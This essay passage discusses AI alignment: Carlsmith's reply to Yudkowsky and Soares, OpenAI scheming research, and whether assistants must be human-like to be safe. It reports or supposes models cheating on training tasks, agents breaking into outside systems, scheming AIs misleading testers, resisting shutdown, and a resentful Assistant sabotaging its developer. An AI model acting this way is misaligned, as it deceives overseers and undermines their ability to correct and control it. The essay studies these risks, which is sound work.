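In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, quoted a strange example from OpenAI's research on scheming. While reasoning about whether to cheat on a training task, a model kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions", which no ordinary character would do. Carlsmith thought this could reasonably give the impression of an alien mind but was unsure how to interpret it, and odd language doesn't show that the goal behind it is odd. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems during security tests. These incidents show that assistants can do real harm, but we can't tell from harmful actions alone whether they came from a character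 or from a goal outside any character.

The coin test rules out the strictest version of the conditioning hypothesis for at least one assistant. There is much less evidence for the opposite extreme, in which the network has its own long-term plan and only plays the Assistant. Current evidence best fits a selected character plus some further changes, though nobody has measured the extent of those changes well.

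### Whether a safe assistant has to be human-like

If reinforcement learning makes assistants less human-like, it matters whether they can still be safe. Carlsmith's talk responds to an argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As Carlsmith presents it, the argument is that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, that the world such an AI would most like is worthless to humans, and that a superintelligent AI will be able to create that world.

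Carlsmith finds the strange drives plausible, though he notes that AIs learn human concepts from human text and that developers have so far found it fairly easy to train reasonable assistants. He objects mainly to the later steps of the argument. An AI with alien motives will behave strangely in some unfamiliar situations, but this leads to disaster only if it behaves strangely in the situations that matter and its strange behaviour includes seeking power. He compares this to image classifiers, which work reasonably well on most new pictures even though they make mistakes no human would, such as calling a gorilla a school bus after someone has subtly altered the picture.

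Assistants also have a lower standard of safety to meet. They only have to follow instructions safely and accept correction, whereas an AI that will rule the world must have almost perfect values. Carlsmith would not trust a human in that position either. He suggests that an assistant could treat actions such as resisting shutdown as off limits, much as an honest person refuses to lie even if one lie now would prevent five later. Two people can both be safe to deal with even if their ideas of honesty differ slightly.

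This answer is a convincing reply to the claim that any imperfection is fatal. It is weaker for a system that searches hard for ways to achieve a long-term goal, because the search may find a harmful action that its rules don't quite cover. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and also that a scheming AI would deliberately mislead the people who test it. He recommends testing an AI thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it more power. For example, one would want to get to know the person in a human brain emulation first, and not deploy them just after giving them a drug that increased their intelligence and changed their psychology.

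Human-likeness can also make an assistant less safe. People generally don't let others shut them down or rewrite their values, and Carlsmith points out that some safety measures for AIs would be ethically problematic if applied to humans. A human-like character might react to such treatment as a person would. Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that if the Assistant believes people have mistreated it, the model will predict that it is resentful, and the Assistant will then sabotage its developer. They suggest treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, and giving it training text that portrays AIs as genuinely comfortable with their situation. Training it only to say that it is comfortable could backfire, because the model might infer that the Assistant is hiding its feelings.
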